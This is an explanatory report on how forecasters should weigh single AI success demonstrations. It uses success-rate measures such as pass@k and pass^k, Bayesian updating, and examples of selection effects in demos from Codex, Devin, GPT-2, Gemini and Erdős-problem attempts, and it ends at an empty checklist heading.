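# How to weigh single-success demonstrations when forecasting AI capabilities

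## What a demonstration, a success rate and a capability forecast are

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often have little more to go on than news that a system has done something once, such as proving a theorem or folding a shirt. A demonstration is a reported case in which an AI system completed a task, however many attempts were made. A system that solves a task once in 100 tries can produce the same video as one that solves it 80 times in 100. Viewers have to decide how much that one success should change their predictions about the next attempt, or about next year's systems.

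*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example of this. It introduces Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs, and shows correct solutions Codex produced for three problems. The probability that a single attempt passes the tests is 0.9 for the first problem, 0.17 for the second and 0.005 for the third. A reader might guess from the solutions that the third problem was the hardest, but could hardly guess that the model fails it 199 times in 200.

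### Kinds of demonstration

An existence proof is a demonstration used to show that a system can do something at least once under some conditions. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, includes videos of the company's robots using a key, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. The roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed these tasks as hard challenges for robots. The videos work as existence proofs. The company also admitted that its robots were often inconsistent and reported an average success rate of 52% across the tasks, which nobody could have worked out from the videos.

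The words "under some conditions" also limit what a demonstration shows. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. They took this as a sign that the company had trained it on those particular locks. The video therefore shows that a robot can open this lock, but not whether it can open others.

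*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that one success shows that a system's chance of success is above zero, but no run of failures can show that it is zero. For example, a system that succeeds on average once in 100 tries has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

In a curated demo, someone who wanted the demo to look good chose the task, the run or the recording. Rivière and Denain describe most robot demonstrations as short, heavily edited clips. One video they reviewed, of a robot putting earphones into their case, changes speed so often that they could not easily tell how slow the robot was. They contrast these clips with an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid robot from the company Figure sorting packages, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Figure still chose the task, and perhaps the hour, but the video shows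 many attempts, and viewers can count the failures.

A best-of-many result is the best outcome that a checker, a person or the grader picks from several attempts. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one try at each, and 70.2% with 100 tries, where a problem counted as solved if any try passed the tests. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% with one try and 77.5% when the tests picked from 100 tries. It solved only 44.5% when Chen and colleagues instead picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability. Most of the gain therefore depended on having a checker that could identify a correct answer.

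Three years later, the gap between first-try and best-of-many scores was still wide. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) reported a best first-try score of 41.4% on a set of competition problems. With 200 tries and a method for varying the model's plans, the best system found at least one correct program for 77.0% of them. Both sets of models are long out of date, but best-of-many results remain common. A single impressive video may well be an existence proof, a curated demo and a best-of-many result at once.

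### Success rates

The success rate, which researchers write as pass@1, is the share of first attempts that succeed. Estimating it requires repeated runs, because the same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers too often base pass@1 on a single run or fail to report how many runs they made.

Two further measures describe results over several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools. Its tasks came from customer service, where a company wants the agent to get every refund right. *τ-bench* describes pass@k as measuring the discovery of solutions and pass^k as measuring reliability.

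Both follow from the success rate if the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of another. Call the chance of success on each attempt p. The chance that k attempts all succeed is p multiplied by itself k times. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and in every other case at least one succeeds. So:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

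If a system succeeds on 30% of attempts (p = 0.3) and makes ten attempts (k = 10), the chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 0.028, so pass@10 is about 97%. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.3^10, or roughly one in 170,000. Ten filmed attempts will therefore almost certainly include a success to show, even though the system would almost certainly fail someone who needs it to work ten times in a row.

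| Success rate (p) | At least one success in ten (pass@10) | Ten successes in ten (pass^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | practically zero |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 11% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |

The middle column is nearly the same for a system that works 30% of the time and one that works 99% of the time. A best-of-ten success can therefore help to rule out a very low success rate, but it is almost no help in telling a middling rate from an excellent one. Which column matters depends on the use. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent.

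The formulas need some care in practice because nobody knows p exactly. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and puts its pass^8 at 2.2%, whereas the formula with p = 0.8 gives 17%. *AgentWorld* estimates pass^8 from the trials themselves. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten trials, and only one of them contains nothing but successes. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method is right on average, whereas putting the observed rate into the formula gives answers that are too high on average. But *AgentWorld* also treats the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which ten trials are too few to establish. If the agent's true rate is 80%, that chance is 17%.

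Attempts may also not be independent. Suppose an agent relies on a website that is down every other day. It succeeds 60% of the time when the site is up and never when it is down, so its overall success rate is 30%, as before. But if all ten attempts fall on the same day, pass@10 is about 50% instead of 97%, and pass^10 is about 0.3%, some 500 times the value given by p^k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result that when attempts share a hidden condition of this kind, the true pass^k is at least as high as p^k. It recommends treating a large gap between the two as a warning that the attempts are not independent.

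Averages over a whole benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, can also mislead. If a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, its success rate, pass@10 and pass^10 are all 50%. Putting p = 0.5 into the formulas would instead give a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%. Milletarì and Kundu therefore calculate each measure for each task and then average the results. Finding how far apart the two measures are for actual agents requires experiments. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks, is one of the works relevant to the later estimate of how long dependable performance takes to arrive.

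### Forecasts and how evidence moves them

A capability forecast is an answer, usually a probability or a range, to a dated question about what AI systems will be able to do. The question includes a rule for resolving it. A typical example is Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), which concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The question specifies which organisation's published scores will decide the answer and the hour at which they will be checked. It also gives the starting point, a high score of 38.3% in early February 2026.

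A forecast needs precise wording so that people can later agree on whether it came true. Metaculus, a site where people post and answer forecasting questions, recommends a "clairvoyance test" in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*: someone who could see the future should be able to say definitely whether the event had happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test, because no one has settled how to tell such a goal from one the creators supplied. Ordinary words can also be too vague. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet, made for money, about restaurants that sell meat grown from animal cells. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear how to settle the bet, partly because nobody had defined "regularly sells", and an arbiter had to step in.

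The word "regularly" in a forecasting question makes demonstrations hard to weigh, because it requires a success rate rather than a single success but leaves the rate unspecified. A better question states the rate. In a Metaculus question from 2021, forecasters predict when an AI will solve more than 80% of competition-level programming problems "on its first try", which excludes results picked as the best of many attempts.

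Once the question is fixed, a forecaster needs a starting probability. A good source is the base rate, which is how often, or how fast, similar cases went a given way in the past. As a rough example, Rivière and Denain assessed five industrial robot tasks, of which one, picking and placing varied items, had reached full commercial use by February 2026. A forecaster who knew nothing else about a sixth task might start at around one in five, though five is a tiny sample and another reviewer would have chosen other tasks.

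Bayes' rule then gives the size of the update. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a new system succeeds on either 80% or 1% of attempts, like the two systems in the opening example, and one in ten comparable systems has turned out to be the 80% kind. The odds that the new system is the 80% kind start at 1 to 9. The forecaster watches the system's only attempt, and it succeeds. That result is 80 times as probable for an 80% system as for a 1% system, so the odds become 80 to 9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 90%.

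But the result depends heavily on how often the weaker system would succeed. If it would succeed 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 9, and the probability rises only from 10% to 18%. A single success is strong evidence against "it almost never works" but weak evidence against "it works fairly often". The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows there was only one attempt. The number of attempts is usually unknown, and the section on calculating the update explains how to work out the likelihood ratio in that case.

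### Two opposite errors

*AgentWorld* calls it a common mistake to declare an agent ready after it succeeds in a single run of a task. Experts make this mistake too. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, recounts a 2025 talk in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described riding in a prototype Waymo self-driving car in 2014. No human had to intervene, and Karpathy came away thinking that self-driving had arrived, but there was still a great deal to work out. He summarized the lesson as "Demo is works.any()", a reference to a Python function that returns "true" if at least one item in a list is true.

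It is just as much a mistake to dismiss a success because the company picked the best take. Holson had chosen some of the robot tasks because he believed current methods would fail at them, since they seemed to need a sense of force or many-fingered hands. Physical Intelligence's robots did them with cameras and simple pincers. The newsletter piece *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson's later admission, "I was wrong on all those counts". An average success rate of 52% was enough to refute the claim that such a robot could not do these tasks at all, and anyone who dismissed the videos because the robots were inconsistent would have kept a false belief.

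Even a very low success rate can be useful. On the hardest of Codex's three problems, where one try in 200 works, 1,000 independent tries would have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct program, which automatic tests could identify. The same rate would be useless in a robot that handles glassware, because failed tries could break the glass.

The rest of this report follows a forecaster's steps in order, starting with the wording of the question, because one success is enough to settle some forecasts but has little bearing on others.

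## Deciding which forecasts one success can settle

When an AI system solves a hard problem, the success can bear on five questions: whether AI can do the task at all, how often it succeeds, how much a success costs, which other tasks the system can do, and when AI will reach some level of ability. One success settles the first question. It also settles a dated forecast if the forecast was only about a first success. Otherwise, it is one piece of evidence, and often a weak one.

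### What one success shows about each claim

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that recorded failures as well as successes. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems Paul Erdős posed, picked 68 unsolved ones that he considered significant and difficult. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

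Either solution is enough to show that AI can solve an open problem of this standard. To estimate how often it can, a forecaster also needs the total of 68, which gives a success rate of about 3%. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which introduces another set of open problems, makes the same distinction. It describes AI's best mathematical results as an "existence proof" and says a fixed set of problems helps to supply the missing "denominator".

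The number of problems attempted also matters when interpreting OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% of them led to a result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Solving that many problems is still remarkable, but it isn't a reason to expect the model to solve the next one.

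Looking only at successful attempts makes it easy to underestimate the money and computing needed. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, but Epoch AI spent roughly $20,000 on the whole run, or about $10,000 per solved problem, which is about 40 times the cost of a successful attempt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the computing used for its average result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If the model used as much computing on each problem it failed to solve, the total per result was about 11 times that.

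A success on one task is also an uncertain guide to others. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Fable 5.1 had solved none of the Erdős problems, so anyone who used them to choose a programming assistant would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score. Open-world evaluations use long, real tasks, and someone reads what the agent did. A success on one of these tasks may be a better guide to similar work, but it still doesn't show how often the agent would succeed.

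Forecasts of when AI will gain a capability need a different kind of evidence. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued that extrapolating past progress works best for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it cannot do at all, there is no useful trend, so Erdil recommended reasoning from the task's difficulty, for instance from the computing power and data a human brain needs to learn it. A first success can move a task into the first group, but it provides only one data point, and estimating a rate of progress takes at least two.

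### When one success is enough

A discovery that people can check only has to be made once. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggested that any success rate at all might be transformative for making scientific breakthroughs, and a higher rate merely a bonus. For controlling an aircraft on autopilot, by contrast, the last fraction of a percent may be what matters, and all lower success rates may be equally useless. The reasoning about breakthroughs also applies to attacks, where one success in many tries may be enough to do the harm.

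The clearest recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that had been unresolved for more than 150 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. One proof is enough to establish the theorem, whether it came on the first attempt or the thousandth.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. The check established four things:

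- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid. Several proof-checking programs accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

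*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported that further checks also found no errors. A readable explanation is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

All of these checks establish that the theorem is true, but not how much of the work Claude did, because they would have come out the same if Alpöge had written every line by hand. The main source on Claude's contribution is Alpöge's own account, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes. By that account, Alpöge had the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and guided Claude to the right analogous situation. Claude then supplied tens of steps that left Alpöge "in awe" and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

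Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasized the months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and concluded that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account supports the point about guidance, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a success with a guide does not show whether Claude could have found the proof without one. A forecast that AI would help to prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 has come true, but a forecast that AI will prove something comparable without expert guidance is still open.

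How the problem was chosen also affects what a forecaster can infer from the success. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who pointed out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of very capable AI. That is a good answer to the worry that the problem was singled out only because it turned out to suit AI. But one problem, however famous, is not enough to estimate how often Claude and a strong mathematician would succeed on such problems. For that, a forecaster would need a list of problems fixed beforehand and a record of every attempt, including the failures.

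Within about a week, according to Mowshowitz, a betting market raised the chance that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. The problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, although he also thought 5% had been too low. Both judgments seem right, because the proof was a good reason to expect more from AI in mathematics generally but contained little information about how hard this particular problem is.

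### When the work has to succeed repeatedly

Most paid work is unlike a proof, because the customer wants the next job done too and somebody has to find the failures. If attempts are independent and checking catches every error, then:

average cost of a good result = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose an agent charges $5 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, and a human expert would do the job for $500. If a program can check the work for almost nothing, a good result costs $100 on average, far less than the expert charges. If an expert has to spend $95 worth of time checking each attempt, a good result from the same agent costs $2,000. Low success rates are so useful in mathematics partly because Lean can check a proof automatically once someone has written it in Lean.

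Freelance work has no such checker. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). This is rapid progress, and many of the successes would make impressive demonstrations, but a client who handed over six projects could expect about one acceptable result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The success rate at which delegation makes sense depends on the job.

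AI research is a harder case because it includes both routine work and discoveries. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how one model carried out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague instruction. That success alone doesn't show that the model could also invent better ways to train.

A fair test of whether a model can invent a training method would start with a method that human researchers had recently invented and the model had not seen. The model would get a budget for experiments, and the testers would measure how much of the human method's gain it achieved. The model would need to invent a successful method only once, if people could confirm that it worked.

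Evidence on complete research projects is less favorable than the demonstration. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project whose AI agents wrote research papers that were rejected. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of research, as did a second model with different software. Delegating research to such agents therefore still requires someone to judge the results.

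### Why one failure proves less than one success

"AI can do this" means that some model, with some prompt, tools and budget, will succeed, so one success proves it. A failure rules out only the combination that someone tried, and perhaps not even that, since the next run might go better. CRUX's rejected papers therefore do not show that AI cannot do good research.

The Erdős problems show how much a budget can matter. After the main test, Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up, and solved three more problems. The cheapest solutions to these problems cost $363, $405 and $617, so the original $300 limit would have cut off all three. The requirement to use Lean may have hidden other successes. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model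 could find such a proof and still reach the spending limit before it finished translating the proof into Lean.

Tools can also hold a model back. MINT describes a change to the software around GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC, a reasoning test in which the model takes a series of actions. The official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from its view. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the older material raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

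In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, though the attempt had produced a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Three months later there was a proof. Alpöge's guidance, improvements to the model or both may explain the difference, and a forecaster in August could not have predicted either from the failure.

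Many failures together can still be informative, however. GPT-6 Astra made 172 attempts at Erdős problems that it never solved, which is decent evidence that it rarely solves such problems at those budgets. When a forecast concerns a success rate under fixed conditions, failures count as much as successes. A company that plans to use an agent with particular tools needs to know how often that combination fails, whichever part causes the failures. But Astra's failures don't show that the problems will stay unsolved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

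A success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something only if the success is genuine, and the model may have already seen the answer. In a test of inventing a training method, for example, a model that already knew the human method could score well without inventing anything. The Erdős test avoided this problem at first because nobody knew a solution to any of its 68 problems when it began.

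The grader may also be wrong. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones in OpenAI's release. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. This matters because Lean would accept a valid proof of a mistranslated statement.

Human help is a subtler problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at ten research problems whose answers experts had kept unpublished. The Stack reported that OpenAI thought its model might have solved five. But the rules barred human assistance, and OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model without keeping clear records. A proof produced with such help can still be correct, but it shows what a model and its helpers can do together rather than what the model can do alone. Without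 records, nobody can tell how much the helpers contributed.

One success can settle whether an AI system can do a task, but only after someone has checked for a leaked answer, a faulty grader or human help. Those checks are a limited job. Failures leave the question open, because nobody can try every prompt, tool and budget.

| The forecast | What one genuine success contributes | Evidence needed to settle it |
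|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task at all | Settles it, for the conditions of the success | One success, with checks for leaks, grading errors and human help |
| AI will do the task for the first time by a given date | Settles it, if the success comes before the deadline | The same, plus a reliable date |
| AI succeeds at a given rate | Rules out a rate of zero and makes very low rates less likely | Many first attempts at tasks chosen in advance, with every failure counted |
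| A success costs less than a given amount | The cost of the winning attempt | Total spending on all attempts, including failures and checking |
| AI can do other tasks as well | A hint, stronger when the tasks are alike | Trials on a sample of those other tasks |
| AI will reach a given success rate by a given date | A starting point, but no rate of progress | Before the deadline, repeated measurements on comparable tasks; at the deadline, a measured success rate |

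## Finding out how many attempts lie behind the success shown

People who announce an AI success usually know how many attempts it took, but their audience rarely does. Attempts can go unreported when someone picks the task, keeps one run, tests several versions of a model or edits the recording, and when teams with nothing to show stay silent. Choosing what to show based on how it turned out creates distortions called selection effects. Human help causes a related problem, because the audience never sees the failures it prevented. Most of these choices leave some trace, and asking the right question can often reveal the number of attempts, or at least a rough range.

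### Which task

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition released a series of short videos of Devin, an AI agent that writes software. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) showed Devin building a website, fixing bugs and doing a paid job from Upwork, a site for freelance work. Viewers could not know how many other Upwork jobs Cognition had considered or tried.

The job advertisement was public, however, so outsiders could compare it with the video. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the programmer Carl Brown objected that Devin had not done the advertised task and had spent time fixing errors in its own code. The client had wanted instructions for setting up existing software, not new code, and later backed Brown's account.

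A task that nobody had mentioned before the success is a typical sign of this kind of selection. A forecaster can ask who chose the task, and whether they did so before or after seeing the result. Wu's announcement also included a figure that avoids this problem. Cognition ran Devin on a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, so nobody could favor the easy ones. Devin solved 13.86% of the problems it was given.

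That figure was a much better guide than the videos. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work and recorded 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. tuliren (2024), in *Testing Devin*, reported one full and one partial success in ten tasks. Together that makes 4 full successes in 30, or 13%, close to the one in seven that the earlier figure implied. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and 30 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 31%.

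Devin completed the first two tasks Husain and colleagues gave it, which left them excited about the product. It completed only one of the next 18. If they had published after the second task, they would have honestly reported a perfect record. One of the later failures would also have looked like a success in a video. Devin seemed to have made a working color theme for a web page, but the colors came from the default theme and Devin's own theme had no effect.

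### Which run

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI labelled the best-known sample, a news story about scientists finding unicorns in the Andes, as taking ten tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that a good sample usually took "a few tries". About half of the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had also chosen by hand which samples to publish.

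OpenAI was unusually open in reporting "ten tries", but even that label is ambiguous. If OpenAI stopped at the first good story after nine bad ones, the success rate on that prompt was probably near one in ten. If it generated ten stories and picked the best, several of the others may have been good too, and we can't infer much about the rate from the label. So it helps to know whether the attempts stopped at the first success, as well as how many there were. Later in 2019, OpenAI released about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings, so anyone could read the model's ordinary output.

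If no unselected output is available, the best remedy is to run the task again. Epoch AI did this with the five Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra had solved. The model solved one in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two out of four, and each of the last two in one out of three. All five would have looked equally impressive in an announcement. The budgets and set-ups varied, so these are only rough success rates, but they separate problems the model could solve repeatedly from those where it may have been lucky.

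Repeating the work can be expensive. Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all its attempts, about 11 times the cost of the main test. High costs also limit how many failures a team is likely to be hiding. A company can generate ten short stories for almost nothing, but few teams would pay for a hundred runs at $20,000 each. Anthropic spent roughly that much on one run in which its Claude model built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that evaluators can do dry runs to fix problems before the real test. This is sensible, but it means that a "single run" may not have been the first.

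### Which version of the model

A company can also make many attempts by testing many models. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased versions there and publish only the best result. In a sample of the site's comparisons from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

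To see what a company could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was due to chance, but a company that published only the higher score would have moved up the ranking. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the best of several scores benefits from this noise. The stronger reply is that users keep voting after a model's release, and the new votes gradually remove the luck. LMArena put the gain from publishing the best score at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to shrink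 towards zero with more votes.

Part of the advantage may be real, since a company that tests 27 versions can release the one people like best. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Meta's result came from luck and how much from a better model, because the scores of the private versions are not public.

Sometimes the public cannot use the tested version. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The entry's name ended in "Experimental", which was a clue. A forecaster should check that the name on the leaderboard exactly matches that of a model people can use, and ask how many other versions the company tested.

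The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still let companies test several versions of a model privately. But if a model collected its votes before release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and these are usually worth waiting for.

### Help and editing

In December 2023 Google published a video in which a person talks to its Gemini model while drawing, holding up objects and doing tricks, and Gemini seems to watch and answer immediately. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Gemini had received still images and typed prompts. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had sped up the responses, but not that it had used still images and typed prompts.

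The typed prompts also contained help that viewers did not see. In the video, Gemini works out what a rubber duck is made of after the person squeezes it and mentions the squeak. The BBC found that Google had told the model in a prompt that the duck squeaked. Gemini also appears to invent a game of guessing countries on a map, but Google had supplied the rules and examples of a right and a wrong guess.

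Google disclosed much of this itself in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), published on the same day as the video. Chen included the prompts for a trick in which Gemini follows a ball hidden under one of three cups. Google told the model where the ball started and gave it two worked examples before the test. Chen added that Gemini sometimes failed, for instance when the person swapped two empty cups.

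Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a conference by saying that "all the prompts and the model responses are real" (Fortune, 2023). This is a reasonable defense of the individual answers, but someone forecasting when AI would hold a live conversation about what a camera sees needed to know about the still images, the delays and the hints.

The usual signs that a video has been edited are cuts, changes of speed and notes about shortened sequences. Human help is harder to spot, but a model that seems to guess exactly what the person wants has often been given instructions off camera. A forecaster can ask for an uncut recording and every prompt, including any given before filming began.

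A demonstration with human help can still be informative if the team reports the help. Kapoor and colleagues run CRUX, the project whose agents wrote the rejected research papers. In its first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which required a person to step in. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the agent spent most of the money checking on the app's status. A forecaster can count this result as one success with one human intervention at a known cost. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state how much human help they allow and publish the agent's logs.

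### Which teams report

Even if every announcement listed its own failed attempts, together they would still give too favorable a picture, because teams that fail completely seldom announce anything. The mathematician Terence Tao has explained that in AI work on open mathematical questions, people and companies have little incentive to report that their tool made no progress, and that such reports spread less widely when they do appear.

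Early access can have a similar effect. When Devin launched, only a select group could use it. LeadDev reported that one of them, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, called it very impressive and wrote that the examples weren't just cherry-picked. Cognition had thanked Collison by name for supporting the company. He may well have had good results, but most of the people who would get worse ones hadn't tried Devin yet.

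This kind of selection can't be detected from any single announcement. Detecting it requires knowing who else tried, and for the Erdős problems, a public database and Epoch AI's test now provide some of that information.

Early reports were mainly success stories. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column within months. Most of that help was a kind of literature search, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input. The number of successes therefore depends greatly on whether literature search counts.

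A database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven then began to track AI attempts, including failures. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, only 1–2% of these attempts succeeded. The Decoder also reported Tao's estimate that 1–2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of that time to solve with minimal help. The two figures are easy to confuse, but only the first is a success rate per attempt.

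AI systems have improved greatly since then. By August 2026 they had solved several problems famous in their fields, including the unit distance conjecture, a result Thomas Bloom considers a watershed. But Tao observed in a lecture that year that most of the evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Epoch AI quotes the lecture and designed its test partly in response.

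The database's 1–2%, GPT-6 Astra's 3% in that test and the 6–9% behind OpenAI's October release can't be read as a trend, because the problems were not equally hard. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved early on were obscure and had fairly simple solutions, unlike those in Epoch AI's test.

Selection can also make AI look worse. Bloom chose from problems that were still open in August 2026, which excluded any that AI had already solved. According to Epoch AI, Bloom roughly estimates that AI had by then solved three to five problems of the same standard. The test fairly measures how a model does on the remaining problems, but it understates how AI has done on hard Erdős problems overall.

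### What a selected success can still predict

Selection effects arise even when everyone is honest, so a company's good reputation doesn't remove them. OpenAI stated how many tries its unicorn story took. Arena notes that companies test many variations of a model before release to find the best one, which is ordinary product development. Researchers whose model makes no progress on a problem may have nothing to write about.

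A hand-picked result shows what a system can do on a good try, and later systems may do as well on an ordinary one, as happened after GPT-2's unicorn story. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published about 15 months later, tested whether people could tell short news articles by GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, from articles by humans. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones by hand. Readers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who had dismissed the unicorn story because it took ten tries would have missed how soon models would write fluent news.

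Something similar happened with the Gemini video. In May 2025, Google made live conversation about a phone's camera view free to everyone on Android and iPhones (*Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*), 17 months after the video had only imitated such a conversation. This doesn't prove that the product could do everything in the video, but the general prediction that people would soon talk to an AI about what it sees was correct.

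Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reports that by November 2025, engineers at thousands of companies were working with Devin and it had merged hundreds of thousands of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). This total doesn't give a success rate, and Cognition has an interest in reporting a large number. Still, so many accepted changes would be unlikely if Devin were useful only for making videos.

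These three cases cannot show how often selected successes lead to working products, because all three turned out well. Estimating that rate would require a list of demonstrations compiled before anyone knew which would lead to products.

### A checklist

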